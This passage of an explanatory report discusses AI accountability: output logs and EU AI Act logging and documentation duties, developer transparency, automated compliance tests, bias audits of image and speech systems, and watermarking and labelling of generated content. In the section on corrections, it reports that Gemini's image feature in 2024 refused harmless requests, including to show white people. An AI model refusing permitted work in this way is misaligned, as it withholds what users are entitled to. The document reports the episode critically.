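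The agency should also ask why its software accepted an approval with no consent record. A rule blocking such approvals would have stopped the picture whatever either of them did. Different entries would have pointed to a fault at another stage. For example, if the assistant had rejected the picture but the newsletter had included it anyway, the fault would lie in the link between the review tool and the mailing software. The missing mark is a separate fault, which probably arose when the mailing software copied the file.

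The agency can also use the log to find people who have not complained, by searching for every picture that someone approved without a consent record. It may find thirty people in such pictures, including the woman on the terrace.

Many image generators start from random noise, so the log should include the seed, the number that determines that noise, if the provider discloses it. Paul and Nandy found that the chatbot ran with a setting that varies its answers but did not log that setting for each request. Two customers could ask the same question and receive contradictory advice, and nobody could later establish why. Paul and Nandy also want logs to be tamper-evident, which can be done, for example, by computing a hash for each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry.

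The agency cannot fill in every field by itself, because the provider runs the filter and the rewriting software and may not return the rewritten prompt. Each company holds part of the record, and they can join the parts only if both store the same request number. The agency should ask about this before it signs a contract, since it has little bargaining power after a complaint.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a complete technical log leaves out how people and software divided the work. It proposes recording when authority passes between them, whether the system kept to its declared role, when someone checked it, how they corrected mistakes and who was responsible for the final decision. The paper illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and the Air Canada chatbot case, but neither example tests whether the extra fields help investigators.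 For the advertisement, the most useful addition would be a record of whether the assistant had the authority to refuse the picture.

### Documentation and logs under the AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation before marketing a system and to keep it up to date. The documentation must include a general description of the training data, and providers must give it to an authority that makes a reasoned request. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

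Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The provider of a tool that drafts reports on head scans has to work out for itself which events are relevant.

Providers, like deployers, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. Authorities can also demand access to a provider's logs, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up version shows. The six-month minimum is shorter than the three years claimants generally have to sue under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, counted from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. A hospital that deletes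 its logs after seven months may have complied with the AI Act and still be unable to show what its tool did.

None of these high-risk duties applies before December 2027, but the duties on general-purpose models already apply. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives their start date as 2 August 2025, except for the Commission's power to fine providers under Article 101, which began a year later. Providers must document the model for the authorities, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary on the Commission's template. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models are largely exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk, but their developers must still publish the summary.

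These rules apply to many image and video generators. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The travel agency's generator may therefore have a public training-data summary, even though the Act does not require the agency to log any pictures. The agency still has a reason to keep a log, because data protection law requires it to be able to show that it used the customer's photograph lawfully.

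### How much developers disclose

The most systematic evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, such as whether a company names its five largest sources of licensed data. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed in 89.4% of cases, and the companies could then respond. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

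The averages are not directly comparable, because only nine of the 100 points stayed the same and the researchers deliberately made several others stricter, but other signs of a decline do not depend on the scoring. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the research centre's own summary, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

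Disclosure varies by type of record. Every company published a change log and terms of use. The companies earned an average of 31% of the points for disclosing how they acquired their data and 15% for disclosing what it contained. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although news organisations had widely reported other companies' licensing deals. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about the model itself.

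Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits and competition discourage openness about data. Those pressures cannot be the whole explanation, because IBM scored 95. But IBM submitted a text model for business customers, and a company that trained an image generator on other people's photographs may have more to lose by listing them.

The index contains little evidence about multimodal outputs because Midjourney V7 was its only image generator and none of its models produced speech or video. Midjourney scored 14 in total and earned none of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources. Stability AI, which also makes image generators, did not respond to the researchers, and Adobe declined to take part. The index also came too early to measure the effect of the EU's training-data duty, since companies were revising their answers in August and September 2025.

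Developers seem more willing to describe their safeguards than their data, as OpenAI's system cards for its image and video tools illustrate. But of the 13 companies, only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked, and none released what outsiders would need to repeat such tests. Customers therefore have to trust OpenAI's results on hostile prompts that OpenAI chose itself.

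### Automated checks compared with a manual audit

Paul and Nandy tried to have software check such records. They turned the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 43 pass-or-fail tests, some run before release and others during use. One test compares the hash of the chatbot's document collection with the hash from the last assessment. The test fails if the hashes differ and nobody has reassessed the system.

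Where the law uses a vague word, the company has to declare a number and justify it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, meaning roughly that the system keeps working properly under errors and attacks. Paul and Nandy set the minimum pass rate at

τ = max(floor, baseline − δ)

The floor is the state of the art for that kind of system, the baseline is the rate the provider claimed in its documentation, and δ is the largest drop allowed from the baseline. If the floor is 90%, the provider claimed 97% and δ is 3 points, the system must withstand at least 94% of the test attacks (97 minus 3, which is above the floor). The software stores all three numbers with the result, so an auditor can dispute any of them.

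The researchers tried the tests on the advisory chatbot, which answers 12,000 questions a day, and on a generator that writes 3,500 marketing texts a day. Lawyers and engineers had audited both by hand. The tests found the same problems as the manual audits, eight in the chatbot and four in the generator. Auditing the chatbot took 72 hours by hand and 18 with the software, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures it had flagged. The paper gives no hours for the generator.

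Paul and Nandy report these figures about their own tool in a workshop paper, and twelve matches out of twelve is a small sample. If the tests caught only 78% of problems and each catch were independent, they would still match all twelve about one time in twenty. The paper does not establish whether Paul and Nandy wrote the tests before they knew the audit's findings, or how many false alarms people had to dismiss. The manual audit is also an imperfect standard, because the tests and the auditors could have missed the same problems. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their "failures" depend on their own reading of the Act.

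The 18 hours apparently don't include the time spent setting up the tests. If setup took 200 hours, a company that saved 54 hours on each quarterly audit would recover that time at the fourth audit. The tests may save time for an organisation with many similar systems but not for one with a single chatbot.

Neither system handled pictures or sound. Some tests would transfer easily, because software can check for a log entry, a mark or a change to a file, whatever the file contains. The bias tests would not transfer to images, because they measure features of text such as cautious words and reading level. Misleading content is also harder to detect. The marketing generator's safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful text but let through 34% of test claims that were technically true but deceptive. To catch a misleading picture in a hotel advertisement, someone would have to compare it with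 the hotel. Human review already took most of the 18 hours, so the saving would probably be smaller for video, which is slower to check.

### The limits and costs of records

Datasheets and cards describe a system in general, so nobody can use them to explain why one picture shows a pool that does not exist. The output log is more helpful, but it records the sequence of events, not the reason the model drew a pool. An investigator with the same model version, prompt and seed can sometimes learn more by deleting one phrase from the rewritten prompt and generating the picture again to see whether the pool disappears. She cannot do this after the provider retires that version, and some generators give different results even with identical settings. For most complaints, though, it is enough to know which stage failed and who could have stopped the failure.

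Logs also create a privacy problem, because they contain pictures and voices of real people. The customer on the terrace now has a second grievance, because the agency has also stored her photograph in its logs. EU data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where that law provides otherwise. Unless someone complains first, the agency could delete uploaded photographs after a few weeks and keep only a hash of each one, the prompt and the reviewer's decision. If the customer later produces the photograph, the agency can check whether its hash matches. This check fails if anyone has resized the picture, because even a slight change produces a different hash.

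Choosing carefully which records to keep can reduce the conflict. To catch a misquoted fee, the investment firm needs only a recording of the avatar's side of the conversation and a transcript of the customer's questions, so it can delete the recording of her voice. Records of reviewers need similar care. The four seconds the assistant took are good evidence about the review of one picture, but if managers use such times to rank staff, staff will rush their approvals.

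Documentation can also become a formality. Both of Paul and Nandy's companies had documented their systems in standard formats, but the documents contained no warning of any of the twelve problems. No one updated the chatbot's documentation while its error rate more than doubled. Paul and Nandy do not blame the formats, which exist to inform readers and cannot stop a release. An organisation can set its software to block a release when a document is missing or out of date. This does not guarantee that the document is accurate, and Paul and Nandy warn that a system that passes has met only the criteria someone has written into the tests.

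Honest records can also hurt the company that keeps them. Wan and colleagues suspect that developers publish less about risks than about capabilities partly because disclosure could invite lawsuits. The Product Liability Directive discourages manufacturers from hiding records by allowing a presumption against those that withhold evidence, but it does less to make them keep records in the first place. Its preamble treats a product that lacks legally required logging as breaking a safety rule, which also allows the presumption, but the AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. The provider of an ordinary image generator may therefore still find it safer to log very little.

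## Testing for unfair treatment in images, speech and text

An output log can help the travel agency explain a single picture, but detecting unfair treatment of a group usually requires counting results across many outputs. The right test depends on whether a system interprets people or portrays them.

A system that interprets people can make more mistakes about some groups than about others. It may misread their faces, mishear their voices or overlook their illnesses. The usual measure is the gap in error rates:

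error gap = (errors in group A ÷ cases in group A) − (errors in group B ÷ cases in group B)

Suppose a tool for reading head scans misses 12 of 100 bleeds in women and 6 of 100 in men. The gap is 6 percentage points, but with so few cases the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 14 points. With the same rates and 500 bleeds in each group, the range would narrow to 2.5 to 9.5 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. The hospital should report both error rates as well as the gap, because a tool that misses 30% of bleeds in both groups has no gap. It should count false alarms separately, since a tool can miss bleeds equally often in both groups and still raise more false alarms in one.

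When a system generates imaginary people, it has no real faces to misread. The problem is how often, and in what way, it portrays each group. The first of these has a simple formula:

portrayal gap = share of generated people who appear to belong to a group − reference share

A negative gap means that the group appears less often than the reference. The formula cannot detect demeaning portrayal, such as female doctors in tighter clothes than their male colleagues, so someone has to look at the pictures. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared standard bias measures for five image generators with human ratings of the images and found only partial agreement.

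### What early audits found

The best-known audit of error rates is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of the face. According to Balestrio's (2026) literature review, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, the programs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time. The high average accuracy hid this failure, and separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would have understated it, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

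A follow-up audit found that the vendors named in *Gender Shades* had updated their programs and greatly reduced the gaps. Other face software still had gaps. NIST, the American standards institute, found in 2019 that false match rates differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude. A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, as one did in Detroit.

For speech, the standard early study is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). It tested systems from five large companies on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words actually spoken, was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so it came from how the systems processed the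 sound of Black speakers' voices rather than from differences in vocabulary or grammar.

Companies have since replaced many of the products in these audits and withdrawn others. Microsoft, for example, announced in 2022 that it would stop offering software that guesses gender from faces. The old figures are therefore poor evidence about a current system. Testing is also harder now, because a multimodal assistant can receive a photograph, a voice and a document in one request and give an open-ended answer with no single correct label. The investment firm with the talking avatar needs to test the avatar on the task it performs. It could record speakers with different accents asking for the transfer fee and count how often each group hears the wrong amount.

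### Two hundred surgeons

In an invented example, a publisher of medical textbooks asks an image generator for 200 pictures of "a surgeon." Thirty appear to show women, which is 15%. Another 200 pictures would give a slightly different share, so the publisher calculates a 95% interval. For a share p among n pictures, it is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

which comes to 15% plus or minus 5 points, or about 10% to 20%. The publisher's reference is 40%, the share of women among surgeons in the country where it sells the book. The portrayal gap is therefore 15 − 40 = −25 points. A generator that really drew women 40% of the time would produce about 80 in a batch of 200, and would produce 30 or fewer less than once in a billion batches. The gap is not chance. If the publisher had generated only 40 pictures and found six women, the share would also have been 15%, but the interval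 would have run from about 4% to 26%.

The publisher could have chosen a different reference. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses American labour statistics, in which women made up 22% of surgeons in 2023. The table below compares the same 30 pictures with four references, two of them invented.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Portrayal gap | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
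| Equal shares | 50% | −35 points | No |
| Surgeons in the publisher's country (invented) | 40% | −25 points | No |
| Surgeons in the United States | 22% | −7 points | Unlikely |
| Surgeons in another reader's country (invented) | 12% | +3 points | Yes |

The publisher cannot choose a row from statistics alone, because the choice depends on what the pictures are for. Workforce shares suit a book that describes the profession as it is, but if medical schools kept women out for decades, the pictures will show few women. Equal shares suit a book meant to encourage every student, but they could mislead a reader who takes the pictures as evidence of who does the job. If a company worldwide used the shares in each user's own country, it would show the fewest female surgeons to girls in the countries where women find it hardest to become surgeons. The user's country may also be irrelevant, for example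 when someone in Norway wants a picture of a hospital in Brazil.

The publisher should therefore write down its reference and the reason for choosing it before anyone counts the pictures. Otherwise it could look through the table afterwards and choose the reference that makes the generator look fair.

### How recent image generators portray people

Gupta and Brown's results show that the choice of reference can change a real verdict. They generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations, using five phrasings of each request and four successive versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that people can run on their own computers. Gupta and Brown measured the distance from equal shares and from the American workforce:

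| Version | Average distance from a 50% share of men | Average gap for women against the US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 28.9 points | −27.1 points |
| SD 2.1 | 31.5 points | −27.6 points |
| SDXL | 32.5 points | −31.2 points |
| SD 3 Medium | 29.1 points | −20.4 points |

The newest version, SD 3 Medium, was clearly fairer than the oldest when judged against the workforce, but no fairer when judged by equal shares of men and women. SDXL was the worst on both measures, although it came out after the first two versions. It drew women in only 31% of its pictures of hair stylists, an occupation in which 92% of American workers are women. Some results became worse in SD 3 Medium even though its average improved. Men appeared in 98% of its pictures of pilots, compared with 80–88% in earlier versions. About 91% of American pilots are men, so the generator went from showing too many women,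 by the workforce standard, to showing too few.

*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) measured bias only against an even split between men and women. It tested 30 professions with 50 images each and concluded that none of the four models was better than the others at producing an even split. By that standard, a generator whose pictures of nurses matched the American nursing workforce, which is 87% female, would count as biased.

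Balestrio tested two newer commercial generators with prompts that asked for a photorealistic "person," "individual," "human being" or "someone" and did not mention an occupation. Each generator produced 1,600 pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time. The combined figure of 61.5% women is moderate but describes neither generator. About 96% of the people in each set appeared white. No country's population looks like either set, so the portrayal gap is large whichever reference one chooses.

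Small changes in wording also had large effects. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99.2% of the pictures of "a human being" but in 27.5% of those of "someone." Gupta and Brown found that results varied more with phrasing in the newest Stable Diffusion version than in the oldest. An organisation that tests a single phrasing may get a result that does not hold when a customer uses a synonym. It should test the phrases its own users type, along with any text that a prompt rewriter adds.

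The studies show that a neutral request can produce a very uneven set of people, and that a newer version of a generator may be no better. Their figures don't establish how fair the generators on sale in December 2026 are, because OpenAI has released newer generators since GPT Image 1.5, and all four Stable Diffusion versions are older than that.

### Data, paired tests and missing modalities

Testing starts with the training data. The developer of the head-scan tool can count how many scans came from women, from older patients and from each type of scanner. It should also count the combinations, because a collection can include many women and many patients over 80 but hardly any women over 80. Deployers can rarely do this for someone else's model, because developers disclose little about their data, so they have to test what the system does.

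A paired test gives the system two inputs that differ in only one attribute. If the outputs differ consistently over many pairs, the attribute probably caused the difference. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, list paired testing among the methods that need only a system's outputs, so the provider's customers can use it without the provider's cooperation. They also argue for testing a system in the setting where people will use it. The travel agency could upload photographs of a light-skinned and a dark-skinned customer, make the same request to put them on a beach, and check whether the generator lightens the second customer's skin. Balestrio cites earlier research in which image software lightened the skin of Black people in the pictures it started from.

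*Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that choose between two students, for example for a recommendation. The students had equivalent qualifications and differed only in the attribute under test, such as race, family income or health. An image generator made the student pictures, and software and human experts checked them.

The researchers also tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on text descriptions alone and compared the results with those for pictures. Their bias score measures how far the model's choices are from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. For race, the score was 0.009 with text alone and 0.187 with pictures, which means that with pictures the model favoured one side about 69% of the time if it never refused to choose. For family income, the score rose from 0.063 to 0.154. A school that had tested the model only on written profiles would have concluded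 that it was fair, then seen a different result once teachers added photographs.

Li and colleagues call images a "backdoor" around safeguards developed for text. They may be right, but there are other possible explanations. The pictures were synthetic, and a pair could differ in clothing or expression as well as race. Refusals also count as neutral in the score, so a model that often refused to choose between written profiles would appear unbiased. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

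Contrary to common expectations, they also found that most models favoured students from poorer families. A school that wants to choose on merit alone would have to correct this bias too. Some models showed little bias when matching student pictures with labels but still made biased choices when selecting candidates, so a general bias score is a poor substitute for testing the decision the system will support.

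Removing a modality helps to locate the source of a bias. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), which examines how models write about people in social relationships, tested them with an image, with text alone and with a blank image. Gender bias appeared in all three conditions, so the pictures were not its only source. On one measure, the blank image reversed the direction of the bias in GPT-4o, Gemini and two other models, from favouring women to favouring men. Testers who want to know what a model does without a picture should therefore send text alone rather than a blank image.

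The two studies found different amounts of bias from text alone, probably because choosing between two students is a different task from writing a story about a couple. An organisation can run the same comparison on its own task. If an assistant treats paired applicants alike when it reads their CVs but differently when it also sees their photographs, the simplest correction is to stop sending the photographs. If the difference remains, something in the text is causing it, perhaps a name or a school. For a voice assistant, the equivalent test is to compare its responses to a recording with its responses to an accurate transcript.

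### Who labels the people

Measuring a portrayal gap requires deciding which pictures show a woman or a Black person. Generated people have no identity that could prove the decision wrong, so a label can record only how a person appears to an observer. Both Gupta and Brown and Balestrio made this decision with DeepFace, an open-source program for analysing faces, not for making deepfakes. Its labels cover two genders and a short list of races.

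*Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that one of its two authors checked the program's gender labels on 50 images and agreed with 48. The paper acknowledges that one reviewer and 50 images make a weak check. It also ran the program with a setting that returns a label even when the program finds no face. If software mislabelled 4% of each gender in the surgeon example, a measured share of 15% would mean a true share of about 12%. That error would hardly matter against a reference of 40%, but it could decide the result against a reference of 12%.

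Race is harder to label, because people in different countries divide races differently. Measuring skin tone avoids some of this problem, but skin tone is not the same as race. In Balestrio's study, DeepFace classed 2.4% of the OpenAI pictures and none of the Gemini pictures as Black, yet the people in the Gemini pictures had darker skin on average. Lighting and make-up also affect measured skin tone. Balestrio suggests that the blush Gemini often added to women's cheeks may account for part of the difference.

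Labelling real people by gender or race can hurt them directly. A program with only two gender categories will always mislabel non-binary people. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker), a 2019 audit of commercial face software, found that the software was also less accurate on transgender people. Someone could later use a stored list of employees' apparent races against them. The EU AI Act bans systems that infer an individual's race or sexual orientation, among other things, from biometric data, but the ban does not cover labelling a lawfully acquired set of images.

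When a test needs real people, it is better to rely on what they report about themselves and let them freely decline to answer. For pictures of generated people, several raters from different backgrounds can label each picture separately, with "cannot tell" as an option. The organisation should report how often the raters disagreed, and can then delete the individual labels and keep only the totals.

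### Corrections that cause new errors

An organisation that finds a gap can correct it in three main ways. It can change the data, for example by licensing more photographs of female surgeons. It can train the model further so that it draws a wider range of people. Or it can rewrite prompts before generation, so that "a surgeon" sometimes becomes "a female surgeon". Rewriting is cheap and easy to reverse, and a deployer can do it without access to the model. However, it does not change the model's tendencies, and it works only if the rewriting software can detect when a request already determines who should appear.

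Google's Gemini failed on this last point in February 2024, although Google has not said which method it used. The chatbot had a new feature, based on Google's Imagen 2 model, that generated pictures of people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported on 22 February, three weeks after the launch, that Google had paused the feature after critics, including Elon Musk, accused it of being "woke." Users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the chatbot had apparently refused to show white people, according to Gizmodo (2024).

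Raghavan (2024), then the senior vice president in charge of Google Search, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had adjusted the feature to show people of various ethnicities in response to requests such as one for football players, because its users live all over the world. The adjustment did not account for requests where showing a range of people was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

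If the team had tested the correction only on open requests like "someone walking a dog," the portrayal gap would have shrunk and the correction would have looked successful. A better test also includes requests that name the group, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog," and requests set in a particular place and period. For each kind, the team writes down in advance what a correct picture would show. Paired requests can detect the refusals. If a system draws "a Black teacher" 98 times out of 100 and "a white teacher" 60 times, the gap in refusals is 38 percentage points.

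Image generators may still need bias correction despite this episode. Without any adjustment, a generator may draw almost everyone white, as both generators in Balestrio's study did two years later. Google needed a correction that depended on the request, and tests that covered requests where that correction could spoil the results.

### Testing again after each update

A test result applies only to the version of the system tested, including the deployer's own prompt templates and reference documents. Paul and Nandy, whose software checks companies' compliance records, propose reassessing a system after events such as changes to the prompts or document collection, further training of the model, or a shift in the overall pattern of outputs over 24 hours. The least serious trigger starts an automated test within four hours, and more serious ones add a human review within 48 hours. They designed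 this schedule mainly to test a system's resistance to attacks, but it would suit bias tests equally well.

The organisation should keep a fixed set of requests, photographs and recordings to test for unfair treatment, and store the results with the model's version number. A developer can publish the totals in its system card. Repeated testing produces false alarms. If a company tests 20 occupations at the usual 95% confidence level, about one will appear to have changed by chance, so it should repeat any test that gives a surprising result before it changes anything. Complaints from affected people can reveal groups or situations that nobody thought to include in the tests.

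### What the AI Act requires and allows

For high-risk systems, part of this work will become a legal duty when the delayed rules take effect. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, and take account of the place and setting where it will operate. A provider that trained a head-scan tool only in Finland would need to consider whether it suits patients in Portugal. Providers that do not train a model have these duties only for their testing data.

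The article sets no maximum error gap or reference share, so providers have to choose and defend their own. The travel agency and the textbook publisher have no duty under the article because their generators are not high-risk, although ordinary discrimination law may still apply to what they do.

A provider that wants to compare error rates by ethnic origin has to know people's ethnic origin. EU data protection law treats this, like health, religion and sexual orientation, as a special category of data that organisations may process only under narrow exceptions. The original AI Act contained such an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, analysed. The 2026 amendments replaced it with a new Article 4a, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Providers may use such data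 only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
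- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The provider's records explain why the data was strictly necessary.

The amendments also extended the permission, under the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that deployers can cause bias too, and that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk class, such as tools that score applications for public permits. Article 4a allows these organisations to test but does not require it. The permission already applies, so providers of high-risk systems can start testing before their duties begin.

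Critics of the change worry about privacy. According to Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities warned in January 2026 that the proposed amendments must not weaken the protection of fundamental rights, and the use of sensitive data was among their main concerns. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that the final law weakens or complicates the safeguards on such data. The conditions for using it are as strict as before, but many more organisations can now rely on them, and authorities will find it harder to check every organisation. If organisations avoid sensitive data altogether, however, they may never discover which groups their systems treat unfairly.

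For many multimodal systems, whether the exception applies will depend on the condition about other data. The textbook publisher can count generated surgeons without collecting anything about real people, so it doesn't need the exception. The hospital probably does, because synthetic scans may not reproduce the differences between patients that cause the tool to miss bleeds. Read literally, the ban on access by others would prevent the hospital from sending data on patients' ethnicity to an independent auditor, although the hospital could run the auditor's test itself and send back only the totals.

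## Marking and labelling AI-generated content

A student who opens the medical textbook may not realise that the picture of the surgeon was made with AI. Marks and labels are meant to tell people this. A mark is a machine-readable signal, in or attached to the content, which shows that it came from AI. A label is a notice that a person can see or hear. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark the content, and many of the organisations that publish it to label it. Neither establishes that the content is accurate or lawful, since a hotel advertisement with an invented pool can be correctly labelled "made with AI".

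### How marks and labels work, and how they get lost

Metadata is information that a file carries with its content, such as the date a photograph was taken. An image generator can add a statement that AI made the picture. To protect the statement, the provider's software computes a hash of the picture and the statement together and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against the provider's public certificate, and the check fails if someone has changed a pixel or reworded the statement. The best-known standard for such signatures is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it.

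A signature makes the statement hard to forge but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. A screenshot creates a new file without the old metadata, and many programs discard metadata when they compress or convert a picture. The travel agency's mailing software probably did this to the picture of its customer. Text copied from a chat window has no file to carry metadata.

An invisible watermark is a pattern embedded in the content itself. Software changes the brightness of many pixels, or the shape of a sound wave, by amounts too small to notice but recognisable to the matching detector. The pattern often survives a screenshot or ordinary compression. Someone who wants to remove it can add noise, crop the picture heavily or have another generator redraw it.

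Text is harder to watermark because nobody can change a word imperceptibly. In a method that researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, the software works through the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" part, and makes green tokens slightly more likely. If the two parts are equal in size, a person writing without the software will use green tokens about half the time. For a text with n tokens, of which g are green, the detector calculates

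z = (g − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the green tokens exceed what chance would produce. Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 60%. A text of 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, then has 120 green tokens and a z of 2.8. Ordinary writing would reach that score about three times in a thousand, so a detector that flagged it would wrongly flag almost 3,000 of every million short human texts. With 800 tokens, z is 5.7, which ordinary writing would reach about once in 100 million texts. Paraphrasing weakens the signal by replacing green tokens, and translation generally destroys it.

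People can notice visible labels without software, but the labels are easy to lose. A caption stays behind when someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere. A viewer can crop out a printed notice, and a spoken notice at the start of a recording is lost when someone shares only a later extract. A label that a social network displays is usually part of the page, so a downloaded copy may not have it.

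Providers can also store a fingerprint of every output, a short description that changes little when the picture changes little. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint still matches after someone resizes the picture. It also works after someone strips out every mark, but only the provider can make the comparison. Storing fingerprints raises some of the same privacy problems as keeping an output log.

### Who must do what

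Article 50 divides the work between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which it issued in July, explain the duties as follows:

| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that interacts with people | Ensure that people know they are dealing with AI | When this is obvious |
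| Provider of a generator | Mark text, images, audio and video, and make the marks detectable | Standard editing, or no substantial change to the input |
| Deployer of a system that infers emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to it | Some uses against crime |
| Deployer that makes deepfakes | Label them | A lighter form of label for evident art, satire or fiction |
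| Deployer that publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Label it | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

The other duties also have exceptions for legally authorised uses against crime. All the information must be clear and reach people by the time they first encounter the system or its output. A sentence in the terms of use is not enough, and neither is the provider's mark, because viewers would need software to find it. The travel agency therefore had to label the picture of its customer even if the generator had marked it perfectly. If people are likely to join a broadcast late, a notice at the beginning is not enough either, and the Commission wants the broadcaster to repeat it where possible.

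The deployer is the agency, not the employee who typed the prompt. A hotel that hires the agency and leaves it to decide whether to use AI is not a deployer, and neither is a platform that only displays other people's content. Private individuals acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt from labelling, even when they post deepfakes on social media, but the generator's provider must still mark the output. Article 50 therefore does not require the makers of much of the fabricated material online to label it, so viewers depend on the provider's mark and on whether the platform detects it.

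Older generators had a grace period for marking their output, which ended on 2 December, but it did not cover labels. Nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before the duties began in August, but a public-interest text written by AI in July and published in September needs a label. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities.

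### What counts as a deepfake

The EU AI Act's definition of a deepfake covers much more than forged videos of politicians. It refers to content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events, and the European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic picture of an invented person can therefore qualify. The test is whether some of the foreseeable audience, including children and people who know little about AI, would be misled, regardless of the maker's intentions.

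The picture of the customer drinking wine on the terrace is clearly a deepfake. So is the picture of the hotel with an invented pool, because the guidelines include advertisements that can mislead people about a product's appearance or characteristics. The textbook's photorealistic surgeon is probably one too, since a student could take her for a real doctor, but a line drawing of a surgeon would not be. The guidelines also exclude an advertisement in which mice argue about cheese, ordinary colour correction, and an advertisement showing a real car against a generated background if it doesn't mislead anyone about the car.

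The wide interpretation fits the purpose of preventing deception, but it fits poorly with the word "existing". The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, a business that publishes a realistic picture of an imaginary person without a label takes a risk.

Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works still need a notice, but it may take a form that does not spoil the work. If a work is both creative and informative, the normal rules apply. A label also doesn't excuse content that is unlawful for another reason, so the agency cannot defend the invented pool by labelling it "AI-generated".

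### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify which marking techniques to use, so the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary code, which it published on 10 June 2026. According to the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), no single technique currently meets the Act's requirements that marks be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Providers who sign the code must therefore normally use at least two layers, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, on images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata. If a screenshot removes the metadata, the watermark may survive.

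Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none. One layer of marking is also enough for some products whose output stays in a closed environment, such as a car navigation system that speaks directions. A signatory may use a different technique, or a single one, if it can prove the result is at least as good. Fingerprints and logs are optional and cannot replace the marks.

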